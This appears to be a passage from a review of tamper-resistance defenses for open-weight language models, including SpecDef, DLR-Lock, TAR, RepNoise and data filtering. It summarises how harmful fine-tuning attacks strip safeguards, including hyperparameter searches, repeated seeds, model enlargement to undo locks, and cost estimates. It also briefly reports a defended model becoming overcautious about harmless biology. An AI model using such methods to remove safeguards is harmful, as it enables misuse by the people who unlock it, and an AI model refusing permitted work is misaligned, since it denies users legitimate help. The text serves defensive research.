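Setting α too low can make a model easier to attack than leaving it unlocked. Higher curvature also means steeper slopes, so an attacker whose steps remain stable makes faster progress. At the lowest learning rate, training on BeaverTails took 293 steps to make the ordinary Llama model harmful. With α at 1,000, the runs stopped after 33 steps on average, with 67% harmful answers, although at least one of the three had diverged. The effect was clearer when Rosati and colleagues added SpecDef to a RepNoise model. The attack had produced only 10% harmful answers after 2,597 steps on RepNoise alone, but it reached 70% in about 40 steps once SpecDef was added, and no run diverged. A developer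 would have to check that α is high enough for each model and for each optimizer an attacker might use. SpecDef was least effective against Muon, an optimizer that adapts to the geometry of the weight matrices, and α had to reach 100,000 before all the Muon runs diverged.

Even so, no earlier defense in the paper's tests survived an ordinary range of learning rates, and SpecDef did.

### A lock on all training

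SpecDef does not distinguish between harmful and harmless data. A hospital that fine-tunes a locked model on medical notes should see the same collapse as someone training it to explain bomb-making. Rosati and colleagues list this as a limitation. In an earlier workshop paper, *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues presented blocking training for any downstream task as the purpose of the lock. They compared it to digital rights management, which stops people from copying films they have bought.

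SpecDef differs from coupling because ordinary training makes a SpecDef model less capable, even when the training is meant to add a safeguard. SpecDef ties capability to keeping the weights unchanged, and it protects the safeguard only because the safeguard is part of those weights.

The lock could still suit a developer who wants people to run and inspect a model but not adapt it. Rosati and colleagues also suggest using it to keep users from removing safeguards by accident. This use is less convincing, because such accidents happen during harmless fine-tuning, which the lock also prevents. The researchers hope later work can match the enlarged singular values to particular kinds of data, so that only some training fails. SpecDef also leaves a model open to jailbreak prompts and distillation.

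### The proved limit

An attacker who knows how the lock works can restore fast training. Let M be the largest singular value among the model's weight matrices. According to the theorem, an attacker who accepts a model about k times as large can reduce M to its k-th root. If M is one million, a model twice the size reduces it to 1,000, three times the size to 100, and six times the size to 10. Eventually the curvature is low enough for ordinary fine-tuning to work again.

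The attacker's effort therefore grows linearly with model size and only logarithmically with α. A developer who squares M only doubles the enlargement the attacker needs. The developer can raise α further with almost no effort, but numerical precision presumably limits how far.

The theorem shows that a certain amount of resources is enough for the attack to work, but a smaller amount may also be enough. Rosati and colleagues think a general attack that needs fewer resources is unlikely, but they acknowledge that the published form of SpecDef can be undone more easily than by the attack in the theorem. They did not try to disguise SpecDef, since the general result would apply to a disguised version too.

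They measured the resources needed to restore training on SmolLM2-360M, a very small chat model, with nearly all its layers locked. Restoring training required a model about four times as large when α was 100,000, and about ten times as large when α was 10 million. In the second case, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. These increases are manageable for such a small model. A tenfold increase for a model with hundreds of billions of weights would stop most hobbyists, but probably not a government.

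### What the theorem covers

The theorem applies to methods that leave a model's outputs almost unchanged and can raise its top curvature without limit. A companion theorem states that every such method must work through the weight matrices, where the attacker can reverse it. The proof assumes that the inputs are bounded and that the activation functions, the nonlinear steps between layers, do not have large first or second derivatives. Extending the result from plain feed-forward networks to transformers requires further assumptions, such as that normalization layers never divide by a number close to zero. These conditions are mild for real models.

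The paper also claims more broadly that any safety method for open weights that works by maximizing training time is vulnerable to this attack. This goes beyond the theorem, which requires that the model's outputs stay the same. TAR and RepNoise, for instance, don't meet that condition because they deliberately change a model's predictions on harmful text. The broader claim depends on the argument that bad local minima and long distances are not practical alternatives to curvature. That argument draws on earlier research and is plausible but not proved.

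Another reason the theorem doesn't cover self-destruction defenses such as SEAM, SDD and CTRAP is that they allow the harmful loss to fall, and the theorem is only about how fast it falls.

This exemption is of limited use. If the attacker mixes harmful and ordinary data, the defense works only if the combined loss is hard to lower, which again depends on training speed. The paper's broader argument would apply to that case, although the theorem does not. Rosati and colleagues mention SEAM and CTRAP but did not test them, partly because their designers had not released any models, so whether self-destruction can work remains an open question.

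### DLR-Lock: making each step expensive

Sakamoto and colleagues doubt that a developer can train a model to resist further training, since gradient descent would have to find weights that resist gradient descent. They tried this on a small classifier of handwritten digits, rewarding high curvature while holding the outputs fixed. No run achieved both, although rescaling the weights does. The test is weak evidence about TAR or SEAM, which train for other properties, but it helps explain why SpecDef calculates its weight changes directly.

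Their own method, DLR-Lock, from May 2026, increases the computing resources each training step needs instead of the number of steps. A computer running a model can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them. During training it normally has to keep them, because computing the gradient requires them. DLR-Lock replaces each feed-forward block of a transformer, which is wide and shallow, with a chain of thin layers that has about the same number of weights. In Qwen3-8B, each chain has 143 layers, and each layer passes 4,096 numbers through a bottleneck of 128. The developer trains every chain to imitate the block it replaces, then trains the chains together so the whole model imitates the original's output probabilities.

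Sakamoto and colleagues prove that, if activations take up most of the memory, the GPU-hours needed for fine-tuning rise at least in proportion to the width divided by the bottleneck, here 4,096 / 128 = 32. But the proof assumes the attacker stores every activation. A standard technique instead recomputes activations when they are needed, which saves much of the memory but requires about a third more computation.

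The measurements are therefore more informative. On encyclopedia text, the unlocked Qwen3-1.7B matched the locked version's best loss with a tenth as much training data. The gap in data was smaller on BeaverTails, where Sakamoto and colleagues used three models they had pretrained. The unlocked versions needed between a third and a half as much data, and the locked ones took 17 to 39 times as long to reach their own best loss. Some of that time was due to unoptimized code. The researchers did not check whether the resulting models gave harmful answers.

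A 39-fold increase in cost would turn a $200 attack, like the one Lermen and colleagues ran on Llama 2-Chat 70B, into one costing about $7,800. That would discourage casual misuse but not a determined group. Costs for honest users would rise by the same factor, as Sakamoto and colleagues acknowledge.

In a test with chains of one to 142 layers, the model with a single layer per block resisted learning as well as the deepest one, so the length of the chains does not explain why locked models learn less from the same data. Depth affected only the time per step. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute the resistance to the mismatch between the new blocks and the original architecture. Another possibility is that a block trained briefly to imitate another is a poorer starting point for further learning.

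DLR-Lock also caused a large loss of utility in the largest model tested, Qwen3-8B, whose MMLU score fell from 73.0% to 58.1%, a bigger drop than TAR caused. The DLR-Lock paper predicts that more imitation training, on the developer's original data, would shrink the drop. Results from the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, give this some support, since tripling the second stage of training brought its predictions of encyclopedia text back to the original level.

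Turning the locked Qwen3-0.6B back into an ordinary model took slightly more computation than locking it, or about 50 times as much as one fine-tuning run. That is too much trouble for a single task, but for a model this small it takes one H100 chip only several hours. Only one person has to do it, because they can then publish the unlocked copy.

### Locks with a key

A lock on all training would be more acceptable if the developer could open it for some users. *Secret Coordinates*, an MIT project report by Choi, explores a version of this. The developer applies a secret transformation to the weights that leaves the outputs unchanged, then publishes the transformed weights. Someone with the key can reverse the transformation, make a simple edit and reapply it. Without the key, the same edit is spread across the whole matrix.

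Suppose the useful edit to a two-layer linear model adjusts each of d internal features separately, with adjustments that average zero, and the key is a random rotation. Choi proves that an attacker who adjusts features one by one in the published weights can reproduce on average only 2/(d + 2) of the edit, measured by its squared size. With 4,096 features, that is about 0.05%.

The protection disappears when the attacker uses a more general kind of update. Rotating an edit does not change its rank (the number of independent directions in which it acts), so LoRA can represent the hidden edit if LoRA's own rank is high enough, and full fine-tuning can represent it too. Attackers usually remove safeguards with these two methods, so a rotation key gives little protection against harmful fine-tuning.

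Choi also considers keys that stretch some directions much more than others, which makes training from the published weights unstable or slow, the same kind of obstacle that SpecDef creates. Sakamoto and colleagues point out that an informed attacker can reverse such a transformation between two linear layers with negligible effort, whatever secret matrix the developer chose.

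## Independent tests with varied and longer fine-tuning

In most of the experiments so far, the people who designed a defense also chose the attacks on it. Other groups have usually found the defenses weaker. Casper and colleagues observe that papers on defenses often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but that the best defenses last only several hundred steps when outsiders attack them. Defenses that do last tend to greatly reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

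### Repeating the designers' attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues first reran the RepNoise designers' attacks on the model those designers had released, using the same code, data and settings, except that they shuffled the training examples. The original code had switched shuffling off, so every run of an attack gave the same result. With shuffling, five runs of the same attack gave very different results. The published scores lay within the range of these results, so the designers had reported them correctly. But at two of the three learning rates, the most successful of the five runs made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the undefended Llama 2 model.

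An attacker can repeat a failed attack as often as they like. If a third of runs succeed, five runs give an 87% chance of at least one success.

TAR had the same problem. At the designers' request, Qi, Wei and colleagues mainly tested the corrected version of the biosecurity model. They ran three attacks from the TAR paper five times each. The paper had reported that two of them failed completely and the third raised the WMDP score to about 45%, but the best of the five runs exceeded 60% for each attack. Llama scored about 70% before the defense was applied.

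The choice of software also affected the results. Both groups of designers had written their own training programs. When Qi, Wei and colleagues ran the attacks with a standard program from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open-weight models, the RepNoise model became as harmful as the undefended one, and the attacks on TAR succeeded more consistently. An attacker would probably start with the standard program, because it takes the least effort.

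They also looked into why some attacks on TAR had failed. In those runs, the gradients were extremely large in the first few steps and the attacker's loss rose sharply. They suspect that the resulting oversized updates damaged the model. When they changed the training schedule to avoid this instability, the attack recovered most of the hazardous knowledge every time. TAR's protection may therefore have depended partly on the attacker's training becoming unstable at the start, which is similar to the obstacle SpecDef creates deliberately.

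Another experiment tested whether TAR had removed the knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned the model only on harmless biology texts from the collection that TAR's designers had used to preserve ordinary knowledge. Its WMDP score still largely recovered, so the model must have retained much of the knowledge, as the RepNoise model had.

The first version of the TAR model revealed some of this knowledge without any training. It scored no better than guessing on WMDP in the benchmark's standard format, but more than 45% when the researchers asked the same questions in Llama's chat format and read the full answers. The corrected version no longer had this weakness, but it had become overcautious about harmless biology questions. It also did worse than the original Llama on a wide range of tasks and answered some harmful requests that the original refused.

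Qi, Wei and colleagues still see value in this work. They write that the defenses may make attacks harder in some cases and that later versions could be more durable. They would also consider it progress if a defense only prevented people from removing safeguards by accident. They mainly ask designers to specify exactly which attacks a defense should withstand, as ratings for burglar-resistant safes do. A "TL-15" rating, for example, means that an expert with common tools needs at least 15 minutes to break in. The comparison makes the defenses look somewhat stronger than they are, because a person with a private copy of a model, unlike a burglar, doesn't have to finish before someone comes.

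### How many steps it takes to relearn biology

When they introduced SpecDef, Rosati and colleagues compared ten earlier defenses, using models that other groups had trained and published. The defenses included TAR, RepNoise, RMU, Representation Rerouting, and the unlearning methods ELM, GradDiff, NPO, NPO-SAM and SimNPO. Some of these methods were not designed to resist relearning. The researchers trained each model on 1,020 biology questions from WMDP and tested it on 255 others, stopping when it scored 60% or after 510 steps. They did three runs at each of five learning rates.

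| Starting model | Score before training | Steps to 60%, slowest rate | Steps to 60%, second-slowest rate | Steps to 60%, fastest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 33 | 20 |
| Representation Rerouting | 25.1% | 300* | 33 | 23 |
| RMU | 25.9% | Not reached | 40 | 23 |
| SimNPO | 33.7% | Not reached | 63 | 30 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | Not reached | 40 | 33 |
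| NPO | 28.2% | Not reached | 66 | 46 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | Not reached | 223* | 50 |
| NPO-SAM | 27.5% | Not reached | 73 | 63 |
| TAR | 29.0% | Not reached | 126 | 66 |

\* At least one of the three runs did not reach 60%.

The tenth defense, a model trained on filtered data, lasted longer than any of these at the fastest rate.

Most of the defenses looked strong at the slowest rate. TAR's score was only 31% after 510 steps, so someone who tested it only at that rate would have called it a success. At the second-slowest rate, TAR's score reached 60% after 126 steps. RepNoise gave a similar result in the separate test with harmful answers from BeaverTails. It resisted fine-tuning at the slowest rate, but at the next rate the share of harmful answers passed 60% after about 216 steps.

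TAR still had some effect, since at the four faster rates the model it protected needed three to seven times as many steps as the undefended model. These ratios are unreliable because the researchers checked the score only every ten steps, and the "10" for the undefended model means that it had passed 60% by the first check. The undefended model also started from a higher score. And since the training data were exam questions, the attack may have taught the models exam technique as well as biology. The absolute step counts are more informative, and they are all small.

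### Searching for the worst attack

Someone determined to make a harmful model would try many settings and keep the best result. Hossain and colleagues imitated this in TamperBench. For each combination of 21 models and nine kinds of tampering, an automatic search tried 40 settings, for 7,560 trials in all. From each search, they kept the most harmful derivative that had lost no more than 10% of its ability.

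All 21 models had a worst StrongREJECT score above 0.74. They included five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose weights the designers of the defenses had released. Two of the defenses were TAR and Representation Rerouting. The other three, ReFAT, CRL and LAT, also train a model to withstand interference with its hidden states or to disrupt harmful ones.

The kind of harmful fine-tuning made little difference. Averaged over all models, the worst scores for the six kinds ranged from 0.76 to 0.84. A method that combines fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts had the highest average, but plain fine-tuning on harmful examples came close, at 0.82. An attacker seems to need only plain fine-tuning and the patience to try different settings.

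Ordinary safety training did not reliably help either. Qwen3 chat models were usually somewhat less harmful after tampering than the base models they came from. The pattern was reversed for Llama 3. Its chat and base models refused about equally often, so the chat models were apparently more harmful because they gave better answers to harmful questions.

Hossain and colleagues saw partial improvements in only two of the five defended models, CRL and TAR. CRL barely changed the worst score, which was 0.87 compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. TAR reduced it by 0.12, to about 0.76, but also removed most of the model's measured ability. Before any tampering, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives a little over 0.10, while the CRL and undefended models both scored about 0.45. Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 points of this 27-point drop to answers in the wrong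 format and the other 19 to wrong answers. TAR's designers had measured a much smaller loss on MMLU, an easier test.

The loss also makes the harmfulness score hard to interpret. A weak model gets a lower StrongREJECT score even if it never refuses, so some of the reduction of 0.12 may come from the model's weakness rather than from resistance to tampering. The 10% limit doesn't correct for this, because it applies to the defended model's own score of 0.18. An attacker who wanted a useful assistant would do better to remove the safeguards from the ordinary Llama model.

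Hossain and colleagues then built defended models themselves, applying seven defenses to each of three models: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

- Booster, CRL, SDD and a method called RSN-Tune had almost no effect. On the two chat models, average harmfulness after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended score.
- Targeted Vaccine and a method called CTRL ruined the Llama models, whose MMLU-Pro scores fell from between 0.38 and 0.46 to between 0.07 and 0.09. Average harmfulness after attacks was still at least 0.70.
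- TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect on the other two models.

These versions used the default settings from the original papers, which might not suit the newer models, so careful tuning could improve some of the results. The SDD result is still important because this self-destruction defense was separable in this test. The attacks produced nearly the usual harmfulness with a loss of no more than 10%.

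### Why resistance runs out

Many of the defenses fail in similar ways, even though their methods are very different. Zloczower and colleagues offer an explanation. They examined the training losses of 15 defenses and found that all of them follow one or more of four templates. Each template protects the model against a limited set of anticipated attacks.

| Template | What the defender trains for | Examples | What it leaves open |
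|---|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | Good behavior survives any small change to the weights or activations | Vaccine, VAA | Larger changes |
| Information removal | Activations on harmful text are useless to an attacker | RepNoise | New activations that form during the attack |
| Look-ahead | A simulated attack ends badly | MLAC, TAR, Booster, CTRAP | Longer or different attacks |
| Coupling | Harmful learning damages ordinary ability | SEAM, SDD | Weights where the link no longer holds |

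The limit is easiest to see in the first template. In simplified form, the defender minimizes

highest value of A(θ + δ), over all changes δ no longer than r

where A is the loss on refusals and ordinary tasks, θ stands for the weights and r is a size limit. (Some methods apply δ to the activations instead.) Suppose training succeeds perfectly with r = 1. The model then behaves well after any change to the weights of length 1 or less. An attacker whose steps each have length 0.01 and point in roughly the same direction leaves the protected region after about 100 steps. The defender can choose a larger r, but then a model has to behave well across a much bigger region, which probably costs more ability. The attacker only has to keep going.

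RepNoise removes information by scrambling the activations that the released weights produce on harmful text. Fine-tuning changes those weights, including the ones in early layers, so the activations also change and may no longer be scrambled.

A look-ahead defense protects against the simulated attacks and similar ones. It can also protect against much longer attacks, as in TAR, where simulating 64 steps gave some protection for hundreds of steps. But the designers have no guarantee of how far the protection extends. Coupling has the same weakness, since nothing maintains the link between safeguards and capabilities once an attacker starts to change the weights.

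This argument explains why a defense could fail after enough training, but not how much training that would take. A region of protection could in principle be large enough to make attacks impractical. Experiments are needed to measure how large it is for existing defenses.

### Seventy-two longer attacks

Zloczower and colleagues tested six defenses: Vaccine, Booster, CTRAP, SDD, an unlearning method called SAM-unlearning, and VAA, which gives extra weight to the safety examples a model forgets most easily. They applied each defense to four models of seven or eight billion parameters and attacked each defended model at three learning rates, for 72 runs in total. Each attack made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. At 21 points during each run, they measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT and general ability with 600 exam questions, so they could see when a defense failed.

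All 72 models were more harmful at the end of fine-tuning than at release, though the smallest increase was only 0.022. The average increase was 0.372 and the largest was 0.520. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, at about the same point as in the undefended model, so most of the defenses did not delay it much.

The outcome depended on the model as well as the defense. At the highest learning rate, the six defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, while the undefended model reached 0.528. On Llama 2, Vaccine limited the final score to 0.393, up from 0.013 before the attack. The attack also raised that model's general ability from 45.1% to 53.7%.

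The clearest success was VAA on Zephyr, a chat model from 2023. Its harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at every learning rate. But as with TAR, the most resistant model had lost much of its general ability before it was attacked. It scored 42.5% at release, compared with 66.4% for the undefended Zephyr, and fell to 37.8% by the end of the strongest attack. Zloczower and colleagues also note that they don't know whether VAA would resist more than three passes.

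The experiment has other limits. Each of the 72 runs used a single random seed, which is a weakness given how much Qi, Wei and colleagues' results varied between seeds. The researchers tested no defense based on information removal. For four of the defenses, they chose the settings partly with the same 600 questions they later used to measure ability. They also trained the defended models themselves and had to adapt SAM-unlearning from removing biology knowledge to refusing harmful requests. A failure on a particular model may therefore reflect a poor version of the defense, though failure on all four models would be harder to explain that way.

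### Harmful and less capable

The runs most relevant to coupling are those where ability fell as harmfulness rose. CTRAP is supposed to make an attacked model collapse into repeating the word "error". On Zephyr, at the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while general ability fell from 57.4% to 50.1%. The model did not collapse, and the attacker got a harmful model that kept most of its ability. Installing CTRAP had already lowered general ability by nine points, more than the seven lost during the attack.

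VAA on Qwen3-8B came much closer to self-destruction. At the highest learning rate, ability fell from 45.5% to 25.5%, about the level of random guessing. Harmfulness rose to 0.363 and then dropped to 0.241, perhaps because the model could no longer write useful answers. Ability also fell at the two lower learning rates.

The strongest example of coupling comes from VAA, which is odd because VAA is an anchoring defense with no term in its loss that links harmful learning to damage. The defense may have left the model so fragile that any hard training would break it. If so, harmless fine-tuning could break it too, but the 72 runs used only harmful data and so don't test this. Qwen3-8B may also be fragile by itself, since Hossain and colleagues' harshest attacks ruined it without any defense.

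An attacker can also stop fine-tuning early, so the best checkpoint for the attacker matters more than the final one. In this run, harmfulness peaked before the end. To show that coupling works, a researcher would have to find that no checkpoint was both harmful and capable. Each run has 21 checkpoints, which makes this analysis possible, and it would be a better test than comparing the first and last models.

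The 72 attacks trained only for harmfulness. One version of the paper, titled *One Step to the Side*, describes an attacker who also trains the model to keep its general ability, and reports that this attack defeated every defense the researchers evaluated. The attack is especially relevant to self-destruction defenses, which rely on harmful training damaging the model. The results of the 72 runs therefore probably understate what a well-informed attacker could achieve.

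Outside groups have tested two self-destruction defenses, SDD and CTRAP, with this kind of harmful fine-tuning, and neither held up well. SEAM has had less scrutiny. Neither Zloczower and colleagues nor Rosati and colleagues tested it, and Feng and colleagues, who bypassed it with reinforcement learning, were promoting their own defense. No outside group appears to have attacked SEAM with the longer and more varied supervised fine-tuning that defeated the other two. SEAM did better against slow attacks in its designers' experiments than SDD or CTRAP did in theirs, so it may not fail in the same way, but almost all the evidence so far that it works comes from its designers.

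Some tampering needs no training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* both found that such tampering greatly increases harmful answers from models with safeguards against fine-tuning. A link between safeguards and capabilities that only training can trigger therefore does not cover it.

### Scoring the whole attack

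A defense that holds for 400 steps and then fails is better than one that fails after 50, but a test that looks only at the final model may score them the same. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose a measure that takes the whole attack into account. Every 100 steps, they calculate

score = (1 − accuracy on WMDP biology) × general ability

where general ability is the average accuracy on three other exams. The tamper resistance integral is the area under this score over the attack. In the published results it runs from 0 to 1, so it works as an average. Multiplying the two parts means that a model has to be both safe and capable at the same time to score well.

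They attacked eleven models for 500 steps each. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, scored highest, at 0.358, and an undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.316. Of the three defended Llama 3 models, LAT scored 0.321, Representation Rerouting 0.297 and TAR 0.145, the lowest of all. The paper's text gives 0.161 for TAR, which is still the lowest. The undefended model is a slightly newer Llama, and each exam had only 100 questions, so LAT's small lead over it means little.

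TAR's safety score averaged 0.917 over the attack, which implies that it answered only about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly, far fewer than it would have by guessing. Its general ability was 14.4%, also worse than guessing. The most likely explanation is that it often gave no valid answer, which would fit Hossain and colleagues' observation that it struggled to follow the required format. The safety score therefore shows that the model was badly damaged, but it is little help in estimating how much hazardous knowledge an attacker could recover.

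The measure is also poorly suited to self-destruction defenses. Suppose an attack strips an ordinary model's safeguards, leaving it with 70% on WMDP and 65% general ability. Its score is 0.30 × 0.65, or about 0.20. If a self-destruction defense works perfectly, the attacked model can only guess, scoring 25% on both, and its score is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. The scores are almost identical, although only the first attacker has a dangerous assistant. To evaluate coupling, researchers need to report the two parts separately at each step, as Zloczower and colleagues do. Measuring throughout the attack, as Dahlgren and Muhamed propose, is still useful, particularly because they found that models sometimes recovered temporarily before getting worse again.

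### Whether higher costs are enough

Designers can reply that a safeguard can be useful without being unbreakable. Casper and colleagues likewise think safeguards can realistically only make tampering onerous. The outside tests do show that tampering took more effort in some cases. Attacking TAR took several times as many steps as attacking an undefended model, and someone attacking RepNoise might have needed a few attempts.

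The trouble is that the attack needs so few training steps to begin with. Seven times 10 steps is 70, which is still a very short training run. Searching for good settings adds more work, since 40 trials take about 40 times as much compute as one, and a beginner might give up before then. But TamperBench suggests the search is not very hard. For most of the defended models, harmfulness was high on average across the malicious attacks and not only in the worst case, so an attacker who chose the method almost at random would probably succeed. Rosati and colleagues conclude that even requiring a substantial training budget would deter only attackers with little skill or money, and would not stop a government from developing weapons.

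The argument is stronger for people who are not trying to remove a safeguard. Hossain and colleagues ran a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data, which is closer to what happens when a few bad examples end up in an ordinary dataset. They also tuned the settings of two defenses, Booster and a version of TAR, against this attack. Booster lowered harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The version of TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, all of these models still reached a harmfulness of at least 0.82.

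CRL gave a smaller benefit of the same kind. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the CRL version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. But 100 harmless examples were enough to undo much of RepNoise's effect.

The defense also makes the model less capable for every user, including the great majority who never try to remove a safeguard. Tuning the defense's settings reduced this loss in five of six cases, but Booster still lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 8 points, compared with 14 at the default settings. A developer who mainly wants to prevent accidental damage to safeguards could instead publish safety examples for users to mix into their own training data. That would leave the released model's ability intact, but it would work only if users chose to include the examples.

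## Leaving the capability out, and what relearning it costs

The defenses described so far start with a model that has already learned the hazardous material and try to keep an attacker from recovering it. A developer can instead remove that material from the training data, so the released model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the model something new, which should take longer than restoring something hidden. Data filtering is the main alternative to coupling. It doesn't make the model lose general ability when attacked, but it also doesn't rely on a trained link that might break.

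### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some with documents related to biological threats and some without. To find those documents, they built a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from about 15,000 papers on worrying subjects. A simple text search then flagged every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training data.

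The strict version of the filter removes every document the search flags. In a milder version, a small classifier reviews the documents flagged in the last stage of training and restores about half of them. Even when the classifier reviewed flagged documents in both stages, filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

In a test on labeled documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Its terms include "bioinformatics" and "memory B cells", which appear often in ordinary biology texts.

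Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, and the filtered models' training data repeated some documents to reach that total. The table gives the models' scores in percent. Random guessing would score 25% on both tests of hazardous biology.

| Training data | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
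| Strict filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Milder filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

Both biology tests are subsets of WMDP, chosen because many questions on the full exam can be answered with shortcuts. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models all answered the same 32% of questions correctly when given only the answer options. The first test leaves those questions out. The second shows the model only the question and compares the probabilities it gives to each answer.

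Unlike TAR, filtering barely reduced the models' general ability. But these models are weak for their size. Training stopped once the unfiltered one scored 50% on WMDP biology, so we can't tell from this experiment how filtering would affect a model near the frontier.

### 10,000 steps or 126

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 scientific papers about hazardous biology. Two passes through the papers totaled 305 million tokens and took about 10,000 steps. They report that the filtered models resisted attacks of up to this length, more than ten times as long as the attacks resisted by models with safeguards added after pretraining. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) interpret the same result as showing how much training is needed to recover the lost performance.

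The filtered models also passed a test that TAR and RepNoise had failed. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text did not improve their scores on hazardous biology, which is good evidence that the knowledge was missing and not just hidden.

Rosati and colleagues reported a very different figure in the comparison of defenses they published with SpecDef. At the highest learning rate they tested, the strictly filtered model started at 41% on WMDP biology and passed 60% after about 126 steps. At a third of that rate, it had reached only 47.6% after 510 steps.

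The training data probably explain much of the gap. O'Brien and colleagues trained on papers, while Rosati and colleagues trained on questions from the exam itself. At six questions per step, 126 steps cover 756 of their 1,020 training questions, and a model is unlikely to learn much virology from that. The attacked model also did better than the unfiltered model, which had been trained on the biology but scored only 53% on the full exam before any attack. Some of the attacked model's gain must therefore have come from learning how to take this exam.

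General practice with multiple-choice questions is not enough to explain the gain from the shorter attack, however. When O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered model on nearly 99,000 questions from other subjects, its score on hazardous biology rose by only two points. The gain came from something specific to the WMDP questions, either their biology or the habits of the people who wrote them.

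The learning rate matters too. O'Brien and colleagues used a single rate, between the two that Rosati and colleagues tried on this model. Since the result changed so much between those two, a search over rates might have found a faster attack with papers as well. The target scores also differ, because 60% on the full exam is easier to reach than 60% on the harder subsets.

The 10,000-step figure is for relearning from scientific papers under one set of conditions, and the 126-step figure is for training for the exam. The larger figure is closer to what a developer should care about, but neither measures how much training would make the model useful to someone building a weapon.

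In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues raised a further doubt in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They rewrote the weights of the filtered and unfiltered models without changing the models' outputs, the same principle as SpecDef. Rewriting the filtered model let it learn the exam's training questions about as well as the ordinary unfiltered model did. Rewriting the unfiltered model made it slower to learn than the filtered one. They also constructed a simple model that contains no information about a task but still learns it in one training step, so even a proof that information is absent cannot guarantee slow relearning.

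They suggest that filtering may give little or no tamper resistance once one accounts for how the weights are written. This claim goes further than their evidence. On questions outside the training set, the rewritten filtered model averaged 54%, compared with 60% for the unfiltered one, and the attacks again used exam questions and lasted fewer than 300 steps. But the experiment does show that step counts can differ between two models for reasons other than what the models know.

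### What filtering cannot prevent

Filtering works on knowledge that appears in a small and recognizable part of the training data. It is poorly suited to removing compliance with harmful requests, because any model that has learned to answer questions can try to answer a harmful one, and no set of documents contains that skill separately from ordinary helpfulness.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data can suppress precise knowledge but not tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply, which a model can show without any particular knowledge. The experiments fit this explanation. In two earlier projects they discuss, both of which filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text, the filtered models were sometimes easier to jailbreak after safety training than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked models from one of these projects and found no consistent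 gain in resistance to fine-tuning.

Knowledge can also be hard to filter. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering but not for narrow scientific topics. They cite a test in which one version of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. They leave open whether filtering can work in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

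Filtering can also affect how well a model later learns to refuse. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They compared removing whole documents from the training data with hiding only the medical words and phrases. They then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with medical words hidden refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary questions. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

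Their explanation is that refusal becomes easy to learn when the model only has to detect unfamiliar words. The same models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily teach them to refuse one and discuss the other. Refusal learned this way still comes from ordinary fine-tuning, so an attacker could presumably remove it as usual, leaving a model that complies with requests but lacks the knowledge to help.

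A model trained on filtered data can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology and put a paper's abstract containing the answer in each prompt. The filtered models did well. Adding Representation Rerouting, which they call Circuit Breaking, prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstracts. They point out that a model offers limited extra help in such cases, because a person who can find the source can also read it. This argument is weaker for tasks that require combining many sources.

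### The price of relearning

O'Brien and colleagues' four fine-tuning attacks together took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours. At Maiwald and colleagues' price of $5 per GPU-hour, all four cost $170. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a single run that updates every weight costs about $50. The calculations below use $200 to allow for a few failed attempts.

Suppose a developer wants removal to cost at least $10,000 for three years after release. If costs fall by a factor r each year, removal has to cost $10,000 × r³ on the day of release. Epoch AI has estimated that hardware performance per dollar improves about 1.4-fold a year, and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. Together these give an r of about 4.2. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts the algorithmic gains at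 about sixfold a year, which raises r to about 8.4.

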